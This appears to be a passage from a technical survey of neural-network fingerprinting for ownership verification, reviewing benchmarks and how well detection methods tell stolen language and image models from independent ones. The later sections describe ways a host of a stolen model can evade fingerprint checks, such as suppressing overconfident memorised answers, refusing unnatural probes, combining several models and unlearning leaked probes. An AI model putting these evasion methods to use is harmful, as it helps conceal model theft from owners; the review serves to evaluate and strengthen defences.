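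Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP on 120 derived and 120 independent models for each source, using 11 combinations of architecture and image collection. IrisFP had a higher AUC than the baseline in all 11, by between 0.03 and 0.18. Among the four methods other than IrisFP, the baseline was the best in five combinations, as often as ADV-TRA, a 2024 method that follows a trail of altered images across several boundaries. According to the supplement to *IrisFP*, preparing the fingerprint of a ResNet18 took 11 seconds with the baseline and about an hour with IrisFP.

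Much of IrisFP's lead seems to come from the 18 extra models rather than from where it places its images. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.916 and the baseline 0.785. When IrisFP had only one altered copy and one independent model to learn from, its AUC fell to 0.792, almost the same as the baseline's. This comparison may be unfair to IrisFP, because two models are too few to select images reliably. But the baseline could also use extra models if the owner kept only the mistakes that altered copies repeat and independent models avoid, much as Guan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Comparing IrisFP with that stronger baseline would show whether its complicated images improve detection enough to justify the extra work.

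The second method, AnaFP, comes from *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Most methods choose the distance between a probe and the classification boundary by trial and error. A probe that is too close stops working when someone fine-tunes the copy, and one that is too far away gets the same output from independent models as from the protected one. AnaFP calculates a range of distances that should avoid both problems, although it has to estimate the range from a few example models. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.957, against 0.723 for the baseline.

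It is not entirely clear which baseline the two studies ran. Yang and colleagues correctly describe it as using images the source model misclassifies. Geng and colleagues describe it as altering those images further, which is closer to one of the 100 recombined methods. The two studies report similar AUCs for it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 source (0.723 and 0.710), so they may have run the same version and described it differently.

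Both studies also still mix tasks that existing methods solve with tasks they don't. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, all seven methods had an AUC of at least 0.999 on pruned models, but on distilled models AnaFP had 0.756 and the baseline 0.616. So even with AnaFP, an independent model outscores a distilled one in about a quarter of comparisons, which is far too often to support an accusation.

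The method with the higher overall score can even be the wrong choice. For a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, IrisFP beat the baseline overall by 0.936 to 0.860. But the supplement to *IrisFP* gives results by type of theft, and there the baseline was well ahead on distilled models, by 0.885 to 0.712. IrisFP made up for this mainly on adversarially trained copies, where it led by 0.978 to 0.727. Distillation is the greater concern for an owner whose model is available only as an online service, so the baseline would be the better choice for that owner in this case.

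### Independent models that have been through the same changes

The 2026 studies use more models than SACBench, but their negative pairs are not clearly harder. The 120 independent models in *IrisFP* have six architectures, so at most 20 of them share the source's architecture. The stolen copies were also pruned, fine-tuned or adversarially trained, while the independent models were not. A fingerprint might therefore detect these changes rather than the theft.

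This seems to have happened to ADV-TRA. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 source, its AUC was 0.025 for adversarially trained copies, so independent models outscored the copies in nearly every comparison. Adversarial training had presumably made the copies resistant to altered images that still fooled the independent models. If the independent models had been trained the same way, they would probably have resisted the images too, and the AUC would have been closer to 0.5. ADV-TRA would still have failed, but the result would have measured its failure to detect theft more directly.

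*NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) introduced a harder set of pairs in FingerBench, a benchmark of 154 CIFAR-10 models. Its 63 positive models are a ResNet18 source and 62 models derived from it. Yang and Lai then trained another ResNet18 on different images and put it through all the same changes, which produced 63 "mirror" negatives. Each negative has the same architecture and history of changes as its positive counterpart, but no connection with the source. FingerBench was published before the baseline appeared, but neither 2026 study uses it.

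Mirror negatives can expose a weakness that tests with unaltered negatives would miss. NaturalFinger's probes are realistic generated images on which derived and independent models tend to disagree. As Yang and Lai increased the share of altered images in adversarial training, the derived models matched the fingerprint less often and the mirror negatives matched it more often. A benchmark with unaltered independent models would have shown only the drop in matches among derived models, and would have understated the method's risk of false matches.

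## Benchmarks for language models and what would make them discriminative

Yang and Lai could make 63 mirror negatives because a small image classifier is cheap to train. Language models cost far more to train, so people who build benchmarks for them mostly collect models that others have already published. As a result, the independent models in these benchmarks aren't controlled counterparts of the source model.

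Shao and colleagues built their benchmark, LeaFBench, from seven foundation models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and TinyLlama. They added models from Hugging Face that other people had derived from these seven by fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation. They also ran the instruction-tuned models under different settings, for example with a role to play, retrieved documents in the prompt, or more random sampling. The benchmark has 149 model instances covering 13 techniques. Pairing each instance with each of 13 source models gives 1,937 pairs.

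Only 65 of the 149 instances have different weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models again, each under 12 settings.

### What the methods measure

HuRef compares weights in a form that renumbering the hidden units can't change. It multiplies matrices that work together. Suppose matrix $A$ leads into the hidden units and matrix $B$ leads out of them. A renumbering $P$ turns them into $AP$ and $P^{-1}B$, but their product stays the same:

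$$(AP)(P^{-1}B) = AB$$

HuRef builds such products from the attention and feed-forward layers and compares the two models' results by cosine similarity.

PDF (parameter distribution fingerprint) is the standard-deviation test that Yoon and colleagues used to accuse Huawei. Renumbering doesn't affect it either, because a standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the numbers.

LLMmap needs only the suspect model's answers. It sends a few fixed questions, usually eight, and a neural network condenses the questions and answers into one list of numbers. The examiner then measures how close this list is to the source model's. LLMmap was designed to identify which model version an application runs on, which is a different task from recognising a fine-tuned descendant.

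TRAP searches for a meaningless string that makes the source model give a chosen answer, such as a particular number when asked for a random one. The examiner sends the same prompt and string to the suspect model and checks whether it gives the chosen answer. The search is slow. In a timing test on four models, TRAP took about three hours and PDF took under a minute, even though Shao and colleagues limited TRAP to 100 search steps.

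### White-box methods near the ceiling

| Method | Access | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | white-box | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | white-box | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | white-box | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | white-box | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | black-box | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | black-box | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | black-box | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | black-box | 0.581 | 28% |

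REEF compares internal representations using CKA, and Gradient compares statistics of the models' gradients. SEF is a simple baseline that Shao and colleagues devised. It converts each answer from the two models into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the models' average embeddings.

LeaFBench can't show whether a new white-box method improves on HuRef or PDF. Both have an AUC of 1.000 for all 13 sources except TinyLlama. PDF is also perfect on every kind of weight change except fine-tuning. The benchmark contains two fine-tuned TinyLlama models, so PDF's entire shortfall comes from one or two models.

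The task may also be too easy. The seven foundation models differ in number of layers, width or vocabulary size, and the configuration file lists all three. A test that compared only these settings might score almost as well as HuRef without using the weights. But it would be useless in a real dispute, because a shared architecture is weak evidence of copying.

PDF's score is therefore weak evidence for the accusation against Huawei. PDF does separate the two sizes of Qwen2.5 without error, which counts in its favour because Alibaba presumably trained both in much the same way. But the two sizes have different numbers of layers, and LeaFBench has no independent model built to Qwen's exact design.

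### Black-box methods near chance

The black-box averages overstate how well these four methods recognise altered weights, because the host has changed only the settings in more than half of the instances. The methods have AUCs of 0.57 to 0.77 on those instances, but 0.51 to 0.62 on fine-tuned models, which is close to guessing.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. If every member of a lineage counts as a match for its two sources, about 14% of the 1,937 pairs are positive. A test that always returned "not derived" would therefore be right 86% of the time, more often than LLMmap (84%) or TRAP (82%).

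The black-box methods also do much worse when the source is a pretrained model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC is 0.889 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and 0.504 for the pretrained version. For the pretrained Gemma, LLMmap's AUC is 0.257, so independent models outscore derived ones in about three-quarters of comparisons. Shao and colleagues think pretrained models answer too randomly to leave a clear fingerprint, but a later experiment suggests the prompt format is the cause.

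### Students filed under their starting weights

LeaFBench labels distilled models by their starting weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B belongs to the Qwen2.5-14B lineage, and a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's output belongs to Mistral's. This follows from Shao and colleagues' definition of derivation, but it makes "distillation" in their results a form of fine-tuning. HuRef and PDF both have an AUC of 1.000 on distilled models because the inherited weights are still there to compare.

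The black-box methods have AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57 on these models. The scores may be low partly because the methods are detecting the effect of distillation, since a student that has learned to write like DeepSeek should resemble Qwen less. DeepSeek-R1 isn't among the 13 sources, so a method that correctly named it as the teacher would get no credit. An owner worried about distillation can learn almost nothing from this part of the benchmark unless each student is given a second label naming its teacher.

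### Test sets from 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on seven lineages of eight models each. Each lineage has a pretrained and an instruction-tuned source, which makes 14 sources, 98 positive pairs and 672 negative pairs. Three lineages are Qwen models of different sizes or generations, included as hard negatives. Stemma's AUC was 0.967, while four earlier black-box methods scored between 0.516 and 0.665. The benchmark again labels distilled models by their starting weights.

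Much of Stemma's advantage comes from choosing good questions. With 40 random multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.751, above all four earlier methods, but it caught only 14% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate. Using only questions that the source gets wrong raised the detection rate to 44%, in line with what Godinot and colleagues found for images. Dropping questions with unstable answers, and those where an unrelated model often gives the same wrong answer, raised it to 67%. Ranking the remaining questions raised it to 88%.

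A harder task comes from Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*. They took 22 models with a documented parent and asked each method to pick that parent from a list of 19 candidates, which gives 411 pairs after removing comparisons of a model with itself. Their own method, BReF, needs the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D to a multiple-choice question. It makes 13 small edits to each question, such as adding a space, and records how the probabilities change:

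$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.4, the value for A is log 2, or about 0.69. For each pair of models, BReF selects the 25 questions on which both react most strongly, then measures whether they react in the same direction.

BReF found all 22 parents. REEF found 15, Model Equality Testing found 14, and LLMmap found 5. ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers shift when a few words of the prompt change, found 7. A baseline that only counted how often two models chose the same answer also found 14. BReF perfectly separated parents from models of other families, but its AUC fell to 0.897 when separating them from other members of the same family.

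That 0.897 doesn't measure false accusations, because many of these relatives share weights with the suspect. For example, a quantized copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the instruction-tuned model as its parent and the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B as its grandparent. Zeng and colleagues count the grandparent as a wrong answer, while Zhang and colleagues count such relatives as a correct match. A method could do well on one set and badly on the other simply because the labels differ.

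Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model reacts to harmful requests. At each layer $\ell$, they average its internal state over harmful prompts, $\mu^{h}_\ell$, and over harmless ones, $\mu^{s}_\ell$, and take the direction of the difference:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu^{h}_\ell - \mu^{s}_\ell}{\|\mu^{h}_\ell - \mu^{s}_\ell\|}$$

The average direction over the middle layers is the fingerprint. It identified the right family for all 76 derived models, choosing from six families.

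This perfect score is weak evidence that the method is good. In a comparison on 48 models, HuRef and REEF also identified every family, although their AUCs on LeaFBench are 0.994 and 0.896. The 76 models were quantized, fine-tuned, merged or fitted with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. None was pruned or distilled, and those two changes weakened the fingerprint most when Xu and Sheng compared six descendants of Llama 3.1. The pruned model's similarity to the other five was 0.29 to 0.34. Unrelated models score below 0.1, so the method might still have identified the pruned model, but with much less room for error.

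*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, telling models apart by their writing. A classifier that combined several kinds of features identified which of eight model families wrote an answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It told two Llama models apart 61–72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and distinguished student models from their teachers in 75% to 99.6% of cases.

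These results suggest that resemblance in ordinary writing can be a poor guide to whether one model inherited another's weights, which is a problem for black-box theft tests that rely on it. The 99.6% comes from a Mistral model and a smaller version that Nvidia made by pruning it and then distilling from it. The smaller model inherited weights, yet the classifier could almost always tell its writing from the original's. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have separate weights, but the classifier told them apart only 61% of the time.

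The choice of prompts in a benchmark could also make the same black-box method look strong or weak. When Modarres and colleagues tested the eight-family classifier on a new collection of prompts, it identified 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice but only 36% of rewritten texts, which leave a model less freedom.

### Whether methods keep their rank

The table gives AUCs for methods in these benchmarks. For the 411-pair set, it compares true parents with models from other families, the comparison closest to the task in the other two benchmarks.

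| Method | LeaFBench | Stemma's set, usual prompts | Stemma's set, raw prompts | 411-pair set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.896 | – | – | 0.968 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.654 | – | – | 0.779 |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 0.665 | 0.652 | 0.703 |
| ZeroPrint | – | 0.617 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
| Next-token agreement | – | 0.556 | 0.988 | – |
| Answer agreement | – | – | – | 0.857 |
| Stemma | – | 0.967 | 0.965 | – |
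| BReF | – | – | – | 1.000 |

The large differences between methods are consistent across comparisons. REEF is ahead of the older black-box methods in every comparison that includes them. Model Equality Testing is also slightly ahead of LLMmap on both sets that include them. The order of the weaker methods depends on the conditions. On Stemma's set, LLMmap beats ZeroPrint with the usual prompts but loses clearly with raw prompts. It also loses narrowly on the 411 pairs.

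The usual prompts follow each model's documentation. Pretrained models receive plain text, while chat models receive the same text inside a template that marks it as a user's message and may add instructions. A pretrained source and its chat descendant therefore receive different inputs. Next-token agreement, which is the method of Nikolić and colleagues without its control models, only counts how often two models continue a prompt with the same token. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, its AUC rose from 0.556 to 0.988 and overtook Stemma's. Stemma still caught more derived models at a 1% false positive rate, 90% against 82%.

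So the usual comparison partly measures which method works best when the template changes. That ability is useful because an examiner often can't remove a host's template, but the result doesn't show that next-token agreement is a poor fingerprint. The same template mismatch may explain why black-box methods fail on pretrained sources in LeaFBench. It may also have helped BReF, which gave all models the same prompts, whereas Zeng and colleagues ran ZeroPrint with chat templates only for instruction-tuned models.

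The sets also overlap. Of the 56 models in Stemma's set, 24 are also in LeaFBench, as are 15 of the 34 models behind the 411 pairs. Good results on all three sets are therefore only partly independent evidence that a method works.

### Requirements for a better benchmark

A discriminative benchmark would need at least seven things. The table shows how far four of the sets provide them. It leaves out the experiments by Modarres and colleagues, which don't test for derivation.

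| Requirement | LeaFBench | Stemma's set | 411-pair set | Refusal-vector set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard independent negatives | few | some | few | few |
| Scores for each kind of change | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A trivial baseline | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Results at low false positive rates | yes | yes | no | no |
| Uncertainty by lineage or family | no | no | yes | no |
| Models hidden from designers | no | no | no | no |
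| Hosts that adapt to the test | no | no | no | no |

**Hard negatives** matter most and are the most expensive to produce. The ideal negative has the same architecture, data and training recipe as the source but starts from different random weights. A few of these pairs already exist, including the two Pythia models that Kuditipudi and colleagues used to produce a false match, and adding them to a benchmark would cost almost nothing.

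Training more models for a benchmark is affordable only if they are small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A graphics processor that completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 83 hours to train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which would cost $250 at $3 an hour. Training 300 such models, enough to support a 1% false positive rate if none matched the source, would cost about $75,000. A single model with 14 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens, as in the Pangu dispute, would cost about $2.3 million. Testing on small models would reveal many faulty methods, but someone would still have to check that the scores behave the same way on a few large ones.

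Benchmarks should also score hard negatives separately. In Stemma's set, 96 of the 672 negative pairs come from the three Qwen lineages, and the reported results combine them with the rest. An overall false positive rate of 1% allows six false matches. If all six were between Qwen models, the false positive rate among those 96 pairs would be 6%.

Separate scores for each kind of change are easy to calculate, but they need enough models of each kind. LeaFBench has 18 fine-tuned models and only seven distilled ones. The 411-pair set has three parent relations for chat training and three for specialised fine-tuning, so BReF's perfect score in each of these groups rests on three successes. Adding quantized copies is easy but doesn't help, because the good methods already recognise them. Benchmarks should instead add heavily retrained, pruned and merged models, and distilled models whose teacher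 is also in the benchmark.

Benchmarks should include a trivial baseline, which is the easiest requirement to meet and often the most informative. SEF has the lowest AUC on LeaFBench, yet it catches more derived models than LLMmap or TRAP at a 1% false positive rate. The answer-agreement baseline on the 411 pairs has a higher AUC than all three published text-only methods. White-box tests should also include a comparison of configuration files as a baseline.

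For a fair comparison, the baseline needs the same resources as its competitors. Answer agreement used 12,623 answers per model, while LLMmap used eight. But running every method at full strength can take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimated that LLMPrint, one of the four earlier methods, would need more than 240 GPU-days. They ran it with a third of its probes and a fifth of the search steps for each probe, so its AUC of 0.516 may understate its performance. A practical rule would be to test all methods at two or three fixed resource limits and report what each method used.

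Measuring a low false positive rate requires many independent negatives, not just many pairs. LeaFBench has about 1,660 negative pairs, so a 1% rate allows 16 false matches. But each source is compared with around 20 instances from each other lineage, so a chance resemblance between a source and one other lineage could produce all 16. The seven lineages can form only three pairs with no lineage in common. Even if all three were free of false matches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false positive rate would be 63%.

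Reporting **uncertainty by lineage** would make this weakness visible. Shao and colleagues report HuRef's AUC as 0.994 ± 0.000, but the ± 0.000 covers only variation between repeated tests on the same models. Zeng and colleagues do better by resampling the 22 suspects, and then the six model families, to see how much the results depend on which ones they included. They score each method by the average of 1 divided by the true parent's rank, so a parent in second place counts as one half. BReF's lead over answer agreement is 0.28, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.44 when they resample suspects and 0.10 to 0.48 when they resample families.

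Resampling takes little compute, but it can't show the uncertainty in a perfect score. BReF's AUC against other families has an interval of 1.000 to 1.000, because any resample of perfect results is also perfect. The earlier calculation for zero errors works better here. With 22 successes in 22 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 87%. If only the six families are independent, it could be as low as 61%. Testing more families would reduce this uncertainty, but the supply is limited because few organisations train large models from scratch.

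**Hidden models** would show whether a method works on models its designers haven't used to tune it. Every set in the table has a public model list, and the designers of a competing method built three of the four. Small choices in a test can change a method's score. BReF found all 22 parents with 25, 26 or 27 questions, but 21 with 20 questions and 20 with 30. When Zeng and colleagues rearranged the answer options, BReF found 18 to 20, and every miss was a Qwen model. The team had fixed the number of questions in advance, but a hidden set would test the method without requiring readers to trust anyone's account.

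The main difficulty is organisational, because a neutral group would have to keep the models private, run other people's code on them and replace them once results had revealed too much about them. Fine-tuning private copies of public models takes little compute, but fingerprint designers can still study the public bases. The 300 small models from the earlier estimate would avoid this problem if the organisers kept them unpublished.

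**Hosts that try to evade detection** are the hardest to include. LeaFBench includes two simple forms of interference, rewriting each question with a small model and adding random noise to the suspect's token scores. TRAP's AUC in these cases is 0.767, higher than its overall average, so they hardly make the benchmark harder. Zhang and colleagues assume that the host doesn't adapt, but acknowledge that a host who knew the source of Stemma's questions could change the model's answers to questions of that kind. A fixed list of models can't represent a host that adapts, because the best countermeasure depends on the test. Someone has to design an attack for each method and redo it whenever the method changes.

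## Evasion by a host who knows the method

Hosts often weaken a fingerprint unintentionally by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging a model for ordinary reasons. In adaptive evasion, the host knows how the fingerprinting method works and acts against it. A method can withstand one of these and fail against the other, as two ways of comparing weights show. One computes the cosine similarity of the weights in their stored order, and the other, HuRef, uses matrix products that stay the same when someone renumbers the hidden units. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports results for both on a heavily retrained model and on a renumbered copy.

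| Comparison | Llama 2 and CodeLlama (500 billion more training tokens) | Llama 3.1-8B and a renumbered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in stored order | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| HuRef | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first comparison only just recognises CodeLlama and misses the renumbered copy, although renumbering takes a thief almost no effort. HuRef recognises the renumbered copy but misses CodeLlama.

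Embedded fingerprints show the same gap. Chain & Hash trains a model to answer unusual questions with randomly chosen words. *The Shape of Ownership* describes a test of it on three models, each under 19 changes that require no knowledge of the method, such as new settings, pruning or automatic rewording. The fingerprint survived in 56 of the 57 combinations. (Fine-tuning did more damage, removing it with two of four datasets.) But when Nasery and colleagues played a host who knew the method, they evaded at least 95% of Chain & Hash's probes while keeping the model almost as useful.

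### What the host knows and wants

Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief hosting the fingerprinted model has its weights, can study or change them for as long as it likes, and knows the published algorithm the owner used. The host doesn't know the random choices the owner made when running the algorithm, such as which questions and answers to use. Security researchers usually make this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, because a key can stay secret even after the method becomes known.

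The host also serves ordinary users, so its answers have to stay useful. It has no other model of the same quality. If it had one, it could use that model to reword every answer, and would have little reason to steal one.

The owner has only black-box access. Nasery and colleagues measure evasion as the share of fingerprint probes that no longer give the expected result. They measure usefulness as average accuracy on four benchmarks (instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia), relative to the same model without interference. A 5% loss would therefore take a model from 60% accuracy to 57%. They ran the benchmarks on models without fingerprints, to separate the accuracy lost to evasion from any lost to the fingerprint itself.

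The tests covered ten black-box schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one billion and eight billion parameters. Most of the models carried either 16 or 128 fingerprints.

### Four weaknesses in ten schemes

Seven of the ten schemes depend on the model repeating a memorized answer. Suppose the secret question were "What is the capital of France?" and the expected answer "Paris". The strictest check requires the reply to begin with that word, so a host can defeat it by slightly changing how replies begin. Looser checks, such as one that also accepts "The capital of France is Paris", are harder to evade but allow more accidental matches. Even so, they didn't help much. For Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme of this kind, the share of probes that passed the loosest check fell from 100% to 12.5% under the strongest interference.

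Interfering with every reply makes the model worse, especially at short factual questions. But a host can be more selective by exploiting a second weakness, **overconfidence**. Fingerprinted models are far more certain of memorized answers than of ordinary ones, so a host can interfere only with the suspiciously certain answers, which recovers most of the lost usefulness. In these schemes, training the fingerprint less thoroughly would make it harder for a host to find, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it sooner.

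The third weakness is **unnatural probes**. Some schemes use an automatic search to find text that makes the source model respond in a particular way, and the result rarely looks like language. One probe from a scheme called RoFL mixes Cyrillic and Chinese characters with scraps of English. A small language model can measure how strange such text is by its log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

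$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the small model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. Nasery and colleagues compared 128 RoFL probes with real users' messages to chatbots, and this measure separated the two almost perfectly. A host could therefore refuse the probes while rarely refusing a real user's message.

The last weakness is **a statistical pattern shared by many answers**. Domain-specific watermarks train a model to prefer "green" tokens, as in the watermarks for detecting distillation, but only in answers about a chosen subject, such as health. The preference leaked into other subjects. When Nasery and colleagues prompted a model with unrelated common words, about 35% of the texts it produced carried the watermark at a p-value below 0.01. A host can therefore learn part of the pattern without knowing the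 owner's chosen subject, and then weaken it across all subjects.

The table shows how many probes they evaded, first as their summary gives it and then with a looser check where they tried one.

| Scheme | Evaded, in the summary | Evaded, looser check | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100% | under 10% |
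| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| FPEdit | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | about 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | very small |
| MergePrint, RoFL, ProFLingo | 100% | – | little or none |
| Domain-specific watermarks | 65% | – | 8% |

The abstract's claim that authentication was bypassed "completely" for all ten schemes goes further than these results. Apart from the watermarks, FPEdit and EditMF held up best under the looser check. Both edit a few facts into the model instead of training it on secret answers. EditMF, for example, adds facts about an invented novel and its protagonist, and the owner can then ask about the book in several ways. Models with edited facts are less overconfident, so the host has more trouble finding the answers to suppress.

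Nasery and colleagues had no obvious motive to exaggerate, because three of them had helped design Perinucleus, which did as badly as any other scheme.

### When a few surviving probes are enough

The evasion rate is measured per probe, but the owner needs a verdict on the whole model. With 128 fingerprints, a host who evades 95% of Chain & Hash probes leaves about six that still work. If an unrelated model had almost no chance of producing any of those random words, six correct ones would be strong evidence of derivation. EditMF on Llama is similar, because about five of its 16 fingerprints (30%) still work, and no independent model should be able to give the name of a hero from a made-up novel.

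With watermarks, combining many answers probably gives the owner a very good case, even if the host evades detection on 65% of single answers. Without interference, the median p-value for a single answer was about $10^{-11}$, and the host's efforts raised it to about 0.05. But 35% of answers still had a p-value below 0.01, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. If 100 answers were independent, the probability of getting 35 or more such results by chance would be below $10^{-40}$. The answers are not fully independent, since they all share the same green lists, so the owner would have to set a threshold using unrelated models. Nasery and colleagues note that an owner could combine queries, but warn that a host might then work out their subject and block questions about it.

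The study shows complete evasion where every probe fails, as in the schemes with unnatural probes, Instructional Fingerprinting, Perinucleus and Implicit Fingerprints. For the other schemes, the outcome depends on how many fingerprints the owner embedded and how many matches the owner requires. An owner who expects evasion would embed many fingerprints and calculate in advance how few need to survive.

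In the benchmark results, interference harmed the eight-billion-parameter model less than the one-billion-parameter model. If that trend continues, a very large commercial model would lose less performance than the table suggests. Nasery and colleagues mainly studied chatbots, and left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. They didn't attack white-box methods, and they note that some black-box methods, such as a rank-based test for checking which model a service runs, have none of the four weaknesses.

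### A host with several models

The assumption that the host has no other good model matters a great deal. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, giving the host three models of similar size, each with its own fingerprint, and letting the host combine their answers. When an owner has trained a secret answer into one model, the other two assign that answer a low probability, so the combined output tends to exclude it.

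Fu and colleagues tested three embedded schemes: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprints. They combined each of six main models, of seven or eight billion parameters, with the same two helper models. Combining the models word by word suppressed every fingerprint response. Choosing among their complete answers suppressed 98% of responses for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100% for Chain & Hash and 78% for Implicit Fingerprints. Implicit Fingerprints, which members of the same team had designed, resisted this second method better because its secret answers read more like normal ones.

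The host lost almost no quality. On six benchmarks, the word-by-word combination matched or beat the best of the three models. Fu and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, and it removed none of the fingerprints.

This kind of evasion requires the host to run three models for every question. It also depends on the models having different secrets, so it would presumably fail if all three descended from the same fingerprinted source. The helpers must also be about as good as the stolen model. That is easy for a model of seven billion parameters, because there are many public models of that size. A thief whose stolen model is clearly better than any public one would have to accept worse answers or steal several such models.

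### Four recommendations

Nasery and colleagues draw four recommendations from their results:

1. Probes should be indistinguishable from users' ordinary questions.
2. The model's probabilities shouldn't reveal which answers belong to the fingerprint.
3. The owner's check shouldn't depend on the model repeating a memorized answer exactly.
4. Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and a host shouldn't be able to discover them by prompting the model.

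The first three recommendations make it harder to find or suppress a single fingerprint, and the fourth limits the damage when a host does find one. The fourth is hard to combine with the third, because a signal that appears in many differently worded answers usually has a common feature, which a host may be able to learn. Domain-specific watermarks meet the third recommendation because their signal has such a feature, and they fail the fourth for the same reason.

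### The argument for resistance

Newer schemes are claimed to resist a host who knows the method. The argument for this depends on three premises: the owner's probes, or the rule for reading the answers, stay secret; the probes look like ordinary use, so the host can't treat them differently; and suppressing the signal in every answer would make the model much less useful. If all three hold, the host can't avoid detection without badly degrading the stolen model.

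A host can always escape a black-box fingerprint by answering from an unrelated model. A fingerprinting scheme can therefore only make evasion difficult, and confidence that it does depends on how hard anyone has looked for an easy method. The table lists the most demanding relevant test in each of five recent papers. The designers of each scheme ran the test themselves.

| Scheme | Examiner's access | Test | Result |
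|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP | white-box | 1,000 steps of training to lower the score, using guessed probes | Score stayed above the threshold |
| Targeted counterfactual fingerprints | black-box | light fine-tuning on half of the probes | In the two stronger versions, at least 70% and 80% of the other probes still worked |
| iSeal | black-box | unlearning one leaked probe; editing the answers | Every verification succeeded |
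| PROSE | black-box | automatic rewording of questions or answers | Every verification succeeded |
| TOPF | black-box | ordinary changes only | Between 54% and 100% detected at 3% false positives |

The first three tests model a host who knows something specific about the method, although none gives the host much time or computing power. In the PROSE test the host rewords text without trying to find the fingerprint, and *The Shape of Ownership* leaves adaptive removal to future research. TOPF comes from Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, who also name robustness to adaptive theft as future work. (This is a different team from the designers of AnaFP.)

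### Keeping the probes secret

The host receives every black-box probe the owner sends. This does little harm while the host can't tell probes from other users' questions, but it becomes a problem once the owner makes an accusation. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *iSeal* that an owner who goes to court may have to show the thief at least one probe and its expected answer. The thief can then train the model to forget that answer, or pass the probe on to others who run the same stolen model, which could make ownership harder to prove in later cases.

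iSeal is designed to make a disclosed probe useless to the thief. A secret key sets up an encoder, a small network that turns ordinary sentences into strings of code, and the owner trains the model to turn those strings back into the sentences. A trusted authority issues the key and chooses the sentences, and the judge uses a new sentence in each dispute. The model's answer includes an error-correcting code, and the judge accepts a close match, so the thief can't escape detection by changing a few words.

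Xiong and colleagues evaluated iSeal on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They simulated thieves who share one leaked probe and try three ways to make the model forget it. iSeal verification still succeeded every time, while the two older schemes in the comparison failed after a few rounds. Deleting words from the answers, substituting synonyms and paraphrasing didn't defeat it either.

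One leaked probe is a mild test, because a host who faces several disputes will see several probes. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that a few observations are not enough to work out the encoder. It shows that changing one bit of the sentence or key changes about half of the code or more. But the proof assumes a linear encoder, and most of their experiments use one. A host with enough matching inputs and outputs can generally recover a linear transformation, even one in which every output depends on every input. The proof therefore supports the claim that the owner has some protection in the first few disputes, but it does not show how many disputes the key would remain secure through.

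*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* tests a much larger leak. Each probe is a multiple-choice question with added text that makes the source model switch to an answer to which it normally assigns a low probability. A derived model should make the same switch more often than an independent one. In the test, a hypothetical host has half of the probes and fine-tunes the model on them, mixing in normal questions to preserve ordinary performance.

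The host erased the leaked probes completely, but most of the others survived. More survived when the designers scattered the added text through the question instead of putting it all at the front. At least 70% of the unleaked probes still worked with the text in four places, and at least 80% with it in eight. The probes are separate enough that the model can forget some without forgetting all, which satisfies the fourth recommendation.

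It is less clear whether the surviving probes would convince anyone. The scheme normally uses 20 probes per model, so if half leak, ten remain. For one of the source models, independent models gave the expected answer to 31% of probes on average. If each probe were an independent trial, an innocent model with that rate would match seven or more out of ten about once in 70 tests. That is too often for an owner who screens many models, and false matches would become more likely as disputes used up more probes. The owner would need a much larger reserve of probes from the start.

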